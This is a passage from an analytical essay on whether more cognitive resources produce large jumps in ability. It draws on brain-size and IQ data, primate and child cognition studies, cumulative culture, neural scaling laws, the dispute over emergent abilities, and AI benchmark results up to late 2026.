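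We can't use the correlation to predict a large benefit either. Brain volume has a standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, of very roughly 10%. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a person whose brain is 10% larger than average should score about

$$0.276 \times 15 \approx 4$$

points higher. Suppose that every additional 10% of the *original* volume adds another four points. A brain ten times as large would then add 360 points. Alternatively, suppose that four points come from every increase of 10% over the *previous* volume. Growing tenfold takes about 24 such increases, so the gain is just under 100 points. For a brain 30% larger than average, the two rules predict gains of 12 points and 11, and no study of people could tell them apart. At ten times the size, they differ by more than 260 points.

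The same rules predict an IQ of about 73 or 54 for a brain one-third the size of ours, like a chimpanzee's. Most people with an IQ of 73 can talk, follow a story and look after themselves, but no chimpanzee can hold a conversation. So we can infer very little about the gap between species from the slight advantage of larger-brained people. Herculano-Houzel had warned against mixing the two kinds of comparison, since variation within a species may have different causes from variation between species.

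### Whether small differences between people point upwards

Another argument starts from how similar human brains are. An outstanding physicist's brain looks much like anyone else's, yet the physicist can do things most people never will. If such small differences in the brain matter so much, slightly larger changes might produce a mind far more capable than any human's.

Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), written for the research group AI Impacts, disputes a related argument, that AI will pass quickly through the human range because the range is so narrow. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow cars are slow because something in them has broken, such as a fuel tank, and repairing one takes an afternoon. Inventing a rocket car from scratch takes a couple of centuries,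 so you can't infer from the yard that your own home-made car, once it can crawl, will soon go hundreds of miles an hour.

Human brains may vary for the same reason. Harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection removes them, but never all at once, so people would differ in intelligence even if the basic design were extremely hard to improve. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one, and that AI surpassed dead brains long ago, which was not significant. One of her readers objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. She agreed and said this was her point, since two brains can look alike and still differ in what matters.

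Grace's reply works against the argument about speed and weakens the argument about possibility. She expects AI to go far beyond human abilities, but she didn't see how variation among people supports this. If the best human brain is simply one with very few faults, we can learn from the gap between it and an average brain how much damage faults can do, but not what a better design could do.

However, the mutation theory leaves some room above the smartest living person, because everyone carries harmful mutations. Suppose there are 1,000 places in the genome where a harmful variant can occur, each person has a 10% chance of carrying each one, and all of them do the same small amount of damage. The average person carries 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Someone with none would be more than ten standard deviations above average, whereas the best person in a million is less than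 five above. Real genes interact, and removing harmful variants might stop helping long before the last one is gone. But if these variants explain much of the variation in human intelligence, the smartest person alive is probably below the limit of even the human design.

The argument also uses achievement as a measure of ability, but small differences in talent can produce very unequal results. A runner who is 1% faster than everyone else wins nearly every race, and a scientist who solves a problem a month before her rivals gets all the credit. Luck, money and teaching also affect achievement.

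### How far the biological trend reaches

The best support for premise 2 comes from primates. Their brains follow the same rule for packing in neurons, and species with larger brains tend to do better on a variety of tests. The disadvantages of a larger brain could explain why ours stopped growing, so it would be odd if this trend happened to end with us. But humans have the largest brains of any primate, so there are no primate data on what happens at larger sizes.

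Comparisons between species contain no case in which only brain size changed. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023) reports that the front part of the human brain does much the same jobs as a monkey's but is arranged differently. Working memory takes up most of the side of a macaque's prefrontal cortex. In people, it has shifted towards the back of that area, and the region at the very front, which has grown enormously, seems to handle more abstract thought. Because evolution rearranged the brain while enlarging it, nobody can say how much either change alone would have improved ability.

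A primate brain somewhat larger than ours, with its design adjusted to suit, would probably be somewhat more capable. Expecting a tenfold increase to produce another gap like the one between chimpanzees and people requires guessing how ability grows with brain size at sizes no primate has reached. A gorilla whose brain was tripled in size without changing its layout might think like a person, or it might still think like a gorilla but have an excellent memory.

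## Whether culture, not brains, explains human success

People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but could not have built a rocket, mostly because they lacked the knowledge accumulated since then. Many anthropologists think accumulated knowledge also explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In their view, people do well mainly because they learn from one another, so each generation starts with nearly everything the last one knew and adds a little.

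Researchers call this cumulative culture. Someone sharpens a stick, a descendant hardens the point in a fire, and much later somebody ties on a stone tip, so no one person has to invent the whole spear. *Eureka!*, a paper on innovation, uses the term "cultural ratcheting", after the toothed wheel that turns forward but can't slip back.

If culture explains most of human success, premise 2 of the default argument loses its best-known example, because the difference in achievement between chimpanzees and humans would be very weak evidence about the effect of tripling brain size.

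### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. The children should have led by a similar margin on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans have a special gift for absorbing culture.

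The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward while someone moved it, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach food. In the social tasks, subjects had to follow a person's gaze, work out what someone was trying to do, or solve a problem after watching a demonstration.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
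| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks children scored 74% and chimpanzees 36%. At two and a half, a child's brain is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, so the equal physical scores are hard to reconcile with the view that brain size alone produces general ability.

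The social result depends heavily on the social learning scale, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to about 20. Chimpanzees may also understand other minds better than these scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object was, even though the chimpanzees knew it was gone.

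The tie on physical tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these tests hardly distinguish one species from another. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. If monkeys do about as well as chimpanzees on these tests, a tie between chimpanzees and humans can't show that the two have equal general intelligence.

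Another difficulty is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Herrmann and colleagues think that children later use their social skills to acquire everything else, but some of this later development might happen without teaching. To find out, researchers would have to test adults who had grown up without culture, and it would be unethical to raise anyone that way.

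Herrmann and colleagues also offer another interpretation of their results. The children did better on some causal tasks, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was (85% against 61%), so the special human skill might be reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to a general improvement in thinking than to a special ability for culture.

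### Stranded explorers and lost tools

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made food from a fern called nardoo, which contains a substance that depletes the body's vitamin B1. Burke and Wills probably skipped preparation steps that destroy this substance. They ate plenty of nardoo but wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

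The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells stories like this one in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) concludes from such cases that human brains are rather limited in isolation. The stories show that a clever person can't quickly replace knowledge that a society took centuries to collect. But the explorers and the people who knew how to prepare nardoo all had human brains, so comparing them doesn't show how much the brain contributes.

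Henrich has also tried to explain how societies lose knowledge. In a model he published in 2004, every learner copies the most skilled person available, and most copies are worse than the original. Average skill then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, $\beta$ is how much the copies vary, and $N$ is the number of people learning. The constant 0.577 comes from the probability distribution Henrich chose. A few lucky learners surpass the person they copied, and a larger population has more of them. If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, about 600 learners are enough to maintain a skill. A harder skill, with $\alpha$ nine times $\beta$, needs about 4,500.

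Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived its population of around 4,000 had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that their descendants stopped doing both. Henrich argued that there were too few people to maintain difficult skills.

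Other anthropologists dispute this. Dwight Read replied that hunter-gatherers make elaborate equipment where food is risky to obtain, and that the Tasmanians' simple tools were adequate for where they lived. They may have given up fish because seals and shellfish were a better use of their time. Critics also note that some of the mainland tools missing from Tasmania may have appeared only after the sea rose, in which case the Tasmanians never had them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and his colleagues argued more broadly that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. The Tasmanian case can't settle the dispute, because it is a single island with a patchy archaeological record.

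The Inuit of north-western Greenland are a clearer case. An epidemic in the early nineteenth century killed many who knew how to make kayaks and bows, and the group went without both until migrants from Baffin Island taught them again decades later. They took up kayaks as soon as somebody could show them how, so they had evidently not stopped using them by choice.

Muthukrishna and Henrich add evidence from Oceania, where larger and better connected island populations had more tools and more complex ones. They also cite laboratory experiments in which volunteers passed a skill down a chain of learners. In one experiment, skill fell faster and further when each learner had fewer people to copy, even though the first generation were experts. This is good evidence that the number of people to learn from affects how well a group keeps hard skills, whatever happened in Tasmania.

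### Societies as collective brains

Muthukrishna and Henrich compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. They argue that no single genius is responsible for an invention, just as no single neuron is responsible for a thought. In their view, new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of previously separate ideas. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. A London School of Economics press release, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), quotes Muthukrishna's advice that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

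Simultaneous discoveries show that particular geniuses are replaceable, but when two able people make the same discovery, it doesn't follow that ability was unimportant. Thousands of people had read Malthus and plenty had visited islands, yet very few of them thought of natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely largely on selected examples and that nobody has studied a random set of inventions.

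Their theory also gives brains a larger role than the slogan suggests. They think larger brains evolved because there was useful knowledge to store, and that this knowledge, including how to cook, provided the extra calories larger brains needed. Their conditions for cumulative culture include "smart ancestors", who could discover things worth copying, and very accurate copying. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that began with mostly solitary learners developed cumulative culture only if copying was nearly perfect.

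Experiments with orangutans suggest that learning from others may even make a species better at solving problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. The Sumatrans solved problems better in zoos, where the two species live in similar conditions. Two species are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that culture and individual intelligence evolved together.

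Chimpanzees raised among people are the best evidence that brains matter. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. Her vocal tract may have been part of the reason, but later chimpanzees that learned signs still acquired little else of human culture. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had also grown up in close contact with human carers, yet the chimpanzees scored 10% on social learning.

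A chimpanzee with access to human culture can't absorb it, and a human without culture achieves very little. Human success depends on having both brains and culture, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage comes from each. Similarly, someone who learns from a library needs both the books and the ability to read, and neither accounts for a fixed share of what they know.

### Steps that happen only once

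Vinding accepts that the human brain is unique, because it is by far the most cultural brain. He argues that it made possible two steps from zero to one. The first was symbolic language, which took us from no concepts of physics or biology to detailed theories of both. The second was technology that builds on earlier technology. He argues that nobody can repeat these steps, though a smarter mind could improve on their results, for example by predicting the motion of the planets slightly better than we can.

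Vinding's argument counts against a simple extrapolation from chimpanzees to humans to machines. If most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans came from a change that can happen only once, we can't expect the next increase in brainpower to produce another gap of the same size.

But we can't infer from this argument how many other steps there are. A Babylonian scribe could have said, correctly, that the step from no writing to writing would never happen again, without knowing that people would one day build machines that calculate by themselves. Being able to copy everything one mind has learned into another might be a comparable step, and people have never had that ability.

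Refinements can matter enormously too. Quantum mechanics refined an existing science and gave us transistors. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of a modern air conditioner. Someone in 1517 who was shown the complete design wouldn't see that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. People in 1517 had language and cumulative technology, so they had already taken both of Vinding's steps. They were also as intelligent as we are, so the example shows that a lead in knowledge alone can make one group's methods baffling to another.

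The human lineage also did not start quite from zero. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a captive group in which different chimpanzees' exploratory actions combined into a new technique that others then learned. This happened by chance in one of three control groups, and the technique was far simpler than making a stone-tipped spear. But if chimpanzees have a small amount of the same capacity we have, our lead may have come from an increase in that capacity after all.

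### Intelligence outside the skull

François Chollet took the argument further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He claimed that most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He argued that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence, and that a smart person raised in the jungle is a hairless ape. He also thought a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. Otherwise, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the great outstanding problems, and he thought they weren't. He expected civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI over centuries, but denied that such an AI could then build something greater than itself.

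Yudkowsky replied that children's need for company doesn't show how much of their intelligence comes from outside. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, but it isn't a blank slate that light fills in. Children reliably saw light and grew up among people as humans evolved, so natural selection didn't favor a brain that could manage without either. Chollet's evidence is also poor, because many of these children suffered severe neglect, which could have damaged them in other ways.

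Yudkowsky's main counterexample is Go. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games, and he doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent the game's strategy alone and then beat a professional. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. This refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation, although few other fields let a program learn everything through self-play.

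He also asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. The figure is invented, but it's hard to believe that progress wouldn't speed up at all, which would have to be true if brains were never a bottleneck. Chollet's essay supports the claim that progress would be slower than the speed of thought suggests better than it supports the claim that no mind could get far ahead of us.

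### Geniuses, gnats and leopards

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence. Grace concludes that an AI only as clever as a person would, on its own, achieve about as much as Alice.

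Grace argues that even a somewhat superhuman AI would not have much better technology than everyone else. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A person twice as clever as anyone else earns a larger share of the same technology rather than getting technology that is twice as good.

This is a strong objection to stories in which one slightly superhuman machine outdoes the world in a week, but as Grace recognises, it is much weaker against the idea that machines in general could outdo people. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with one another, in which case the importance of culture would favour them. They might still lack what people learn from practice and never write down, and people could deny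 them money, legal rights or positions of authority.

In Henrich's model, if an AI can copy a skill exactly, $\alpha$ is zero and no skill disappears, however small the population. One stored file could preserve what people need thousands of learners to keep. But exact copies don't vary, and Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that societies need variation to discover anything new. A million identical AIs could remember everything and still get stuck on the same problem, unless their owners made them try different things.

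Today's language models depend on human culture. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone in 1950 with all the necessary computers and code could have achieved little, because there was no internet to train on. This supports the view that culture explains much of human success. It also shows that machines don't have to repeat the 300,000 years people spent producing that culture.

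The post itself raises a different objection, that human dominance over chimpanzees is only one example. Leopards kill chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are presumably smarter. Grace similarly points out that elephants do not rule gnats. There seems to be no general rule that smarter animals control less intelligent ones. Humans may instead have crossed some threshold, and the post leaves open whether there is another one above us.

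The leopard example is good evidence that a modest lead in intelligence doesn't guarantee power, but it doesn't tell us whether much smarter minds are possible, because a mind can be far better at solving problems and still lose a fight. Chimpanzees can't turn a good idea into a lasting weapon, while an AI with access to our technology could start with weapons that people had already designed.

### Whether people keep the tools

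The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the important question is who has power, meaning the ability to change the world. Human biology has barely changed since before farming, but tools and knowledge have made people vastly more powerful. They see AI as another tool that people can and should keep control of, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, better AI makes people more capable, so it is unfair to compare a future machine with a person who has no AI.

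Grace suggests that an AI pursuing its own goals might have little advantage over a person with an equally good AI tool, at least on large, slow tasks. Someone who can multiply in their head may do better in a supermarket than someone who has to take out a calculator, but the calculator is just as good for buying a house.

A person working with a machine can become the slowest part of the team. Suppose a project has 10,000 steps, the machine takes a second over each, and the person needs a minute to check each one. The machine alone would finish in under three hours, while the team would need about a week of work around the clock. In a competition, people would be tempted to stop checking. Access to a tool also isn't enough, because the person has to understand it well enough to direct it. Chimpanzees in a house full of human tools don't become as powerful as the owners.

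### How much of premise 2 survives

If "cognitive resources" in premise 2 means only brain tissue, the case for culture removes much of the support for that premise. A larger brain was probably necessary for human culture, but nobody can tell from rockets and cities how much better a brain three times larger would be at solving problems on its own. The trend among primates remains as evidence, but it is far less dramatic.

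Cognitive resources also include learning data and better methods, and culture supplies both. Over the past 10,000 years, human brains have stayed about the same size, but people have become vastly more capable by gaining writing, mathematics and billions of collaborators. On this broader reading, premise 2 survives and may even be stronger, because developers can give machines data, memory and collaborators more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain.

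But the growth was mostly in what societies could do. That is better evidence that a large population of AIs could outdo humanity than that any one of them would be qualitatively smarter than a person. Once an AI has learned most of what people have written down, it can't get a second leap from inheriting human knowledge. It then has to discover things for itself or learn them as people do.

An individual AI might still gain something from culture that no human can. Muthukrishna and Henrich think many inventions come from combining separate ideas, and in human societies different people usually hold those ideas. With 1,000 specialised fields, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and most pairs probably have no one who is expert in both. One mind that had mastered every field could look for connections across all the pairs. Some connections would be useless and many would need experiments to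 test, but this is one way more memory and data could improve the quality of a single mind's thinking.

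## What more computing power has bought in AI

AI developers can change one resource while holding the rest fixed, which evolution never did. For example, they can train small and large models of the same design on the same text and measure how much the extra size helps. This makes AI the cleanest test of premise 2, the claim that more cognitive resources produce large differences in ability.

### Scaling laws

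Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI ran this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are fragments of text. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

The researchers measured each model's prediction error, called the loss. For one token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a 5% chance has a loss of about 3, and one that was certain of it has a loss of 0. The researchers averaged the loss over a large body of text that the models had not seen.

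As long as nothing else was holding the model back, the average followed three simple formulas:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is compute, in units of about $10^{20}$ calculations. All three laws are power laws, so multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The law for compute held over a hundred-millionfold range. The shape of the model hardly mattered, since a few wide layers did nearly as well as many narrow ones with the same number of parameters.

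Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but they pointed out that it must do so before the loss reaches zero, because some text is unpredictable. For example, nobody can reliably finish the sentence "My neighbour's cat is called".

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this limit into their formula. They trained more than 400 models at Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, and fitted

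$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would have roughly tripled both. They thought the earlier team had underestimated how well short training runs could perform, because it used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length.

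To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks at a quarter of the size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. The exact numbers in the formula are less certain than its general form, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenges the original paper's margins of error.

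### The price of each improvement

An exponent of 0.05 is very small. If the loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, halving it requires multiplying compute by

$$2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is a terrible return. He thinks the scaling laws, which people often cite as proof that AI scales well, prove that it scales poorly and predictably. Newer systems show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on competition mathematics climbs steadily as compute increases. But each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute, so each equal gain takes several times as much as the one before. Computer scientists associate that kind of growth with brute force. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 differed visibly in quality, and each took about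 70 times as much compute as its predecessor.

Ord thinks better algorithms do not remove the problem. By the estimates he uses, they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, so every point on the curve takes less compute, but the curve stays just as steep.

The same pattern appears well outside language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects decades of records from five fields and estimates how much a tenfold increase in computing power improved performance in each.

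| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil drilling | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

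Elo points measure playing strength, and a lead of 242 points means taking about 80% of the points in a match.

Some of these figures rest on little data. The protein figure comes from five systems, and BP is the only one left of the four oil companies that Thompson and colleagues had planned to study. A more serious problem is that hardware and algorithms improved together, so a statistical fit can attribute to hardware gains that came from algorithms. In chess, the fit attributes 88% of the variation to computing power. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess program would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, while Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so a few years later.

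Chess programs rose from novice level in 1957 to an Elo rating of 3547, 665 points above the best rating any human has achieved. A single straight line fits the whole climb quite well, with no visible change at the human level, which gives the default argument some support. The comparison with people is less exact at the top, because the later ratings come from programs playing each other.

Ord is right about the cost, but premise 2 does not depend on resources being cheap. He accepts that yearly progress has been impressive, and attributes it to how much room there was to increase spending. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. If better algorithms contribute another factor of three each year, effective compute grows a millionfold in less than six years.

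Spending cannot keep growing like that for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year, and ten more years of that would turn a billion-dollar project into a $9.5 trillion one. So Ord's objection is strong against anyone who expects present methods to deliver steady gains indefinitely just by being scaled up. He also thinks the inefficiency may be a reason to expect surprises. People become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, so a much better way of learning must be possible, and whoever found one could run it on existing data centres.

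The factor of a million also depends on ignoring the irreducible term. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's loss should be about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. No mind of any kind could halve that, because even a perfect predictor would improve on it by only 13%. It makes more sense to ask what it costs to halve the remaining 0.25. If a developer enlarges the model and the data in the best proportion, this excess falls as compute to the power

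$$\frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.154,$$

so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. That is still expensive, but it is a very long way from a million. Ord notes that the Chinchilla results bend away from a power law and reads this as even worse scaling, but a curve approaching a floor would bend in the same way.

### Prediction error and ability

Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss counts as doubling the accuracy. But the loss is logarithmic. When it falls from 6 to 3, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 0.25% to about 5%, which is like narrowing 400 equally likely candidates down to 20. A million times the compute therefore produced a twofold or a twentyfold improvement, depending on which measure is used.

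The loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Imagine a detective novel of 130,000 tokens that reveals the murderer's name on the last page. A reader who has followed the clues might give the right name a 90% chance, while one who has only picked up the style might give it 10%. The difference in their average loss over the whole book is

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{130{,}000} \approx 0.00002.$$

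Learning to solve a rare problem barely changes a model's average loss. A small improvement in loss can therefore accompany a large improvement in ability, though a model could also lower its loss by learning something useless, such as a particular newspaper's house style.

The formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses of about 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of less than 3%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

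Games allow a more direct measurement, because the score is who wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. He compared the networks at 2,800 stages of training by having them play about 700 million matches.

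On every board, extra compute at first did nothing to improve the best networks. Then each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, until the networks played perfectly. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones could predict results on large boards from results on small ones.

In the middle of the range where performance rises with compute, a network with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of its games. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, where a player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning. Extra compute may just give a network more strategies to choose from, although Jones says the similarity could be a coincidence.

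Measured in Elo, his results show diminishing returns, since each additional 500 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, where one player's strength divided by another's gives the odds of winning. A lead of 500 points corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, so ten times the compute multiplies a Hex player's strength by about 18, which is a more than proportional return. For chess, Thompson and colleagues' 242 points multiply it by only four. Whether compute appears to have diminishing returns in Hex therefore depends on whether the same games are measured in Elo or in odds.

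### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

A system's abilities might change suddenly even when its loss or Elo improves smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed many tasks, including adding three-digit numbers, on which models did no better than chance up to some size and then improved sharply. If abilities emerge this way, developers can forecast the next model's loss very accurately without being able to predict what it will be able to do.

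Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly right answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, improvement was gradual instead of sudden.

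As in the earlier 100-step task, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of getting any given digit wrong.

| Compute | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 6% |
| 100 | 88% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 73% |

Models improve steadily from the start when each digit is marked separately, but they go from always failing to often succeeding within a couple of steps when only whole answers count.

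Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that abrupt changes inside the models are unusual. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in Hex, which might have meant that a network had learned some key insight. He found none, though he warns that Hex has unusually simple rules. But it is still reasonable to give credit only for whole answers, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. This dispute hardly matters to the default argument, because smooth improvement in the parts can produce a difference in kind. The absence of sudden jumps is therefore no evidence that such differences won't appear, and a smooth curve may give little warning of when they will.

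### The record up to December 2026

Single tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, so researchers have started to combine them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses at least four test results for each model and more than three dozen tests in all. It fits a curve of the form

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c - d)}},$$

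where $p$ is the model's score on a test, $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the test's difficulty, and $a$ describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, much as a chess player who has met opponents from two generations links their ratings. The units are arbitrary. As Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and earlier scores can move by a few points whenever Epoch refits it.

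In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 167, 17 points higher than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. That 13-month gain is close to the trend of the past two years and nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Small differences mean little, because the margin of error for a single model can be several points wide.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians. According to a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) claims 98%. Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but those changes could not account for such a large difference.

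ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Its small interactive puzzles come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its notes. OpenAI prefers that figure, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like result because it comes from the harness used for every developer's models.

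Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released in September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's own figures, in which the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of long professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost.

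### Size, methods, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Larger models explain only part of this record, though people who defend the default argument often credit all of it to size. Kaplan and Hoffmann showed that size matters by varying it deliberately, but several other things changed over the same period. As early as 2022, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a smaller model trained on more text.

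Better methods account for a large share of the gains. Epoch AI compared the capability of leading models with the compute that went into training them, and found that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level. Suppose that compute itself grows fourfold a year, as Ord has it. Effective compute then grows 24-fold, and because these factors multiply, their shares depend on their logarithms:

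$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 24} \approx 56\%.$$

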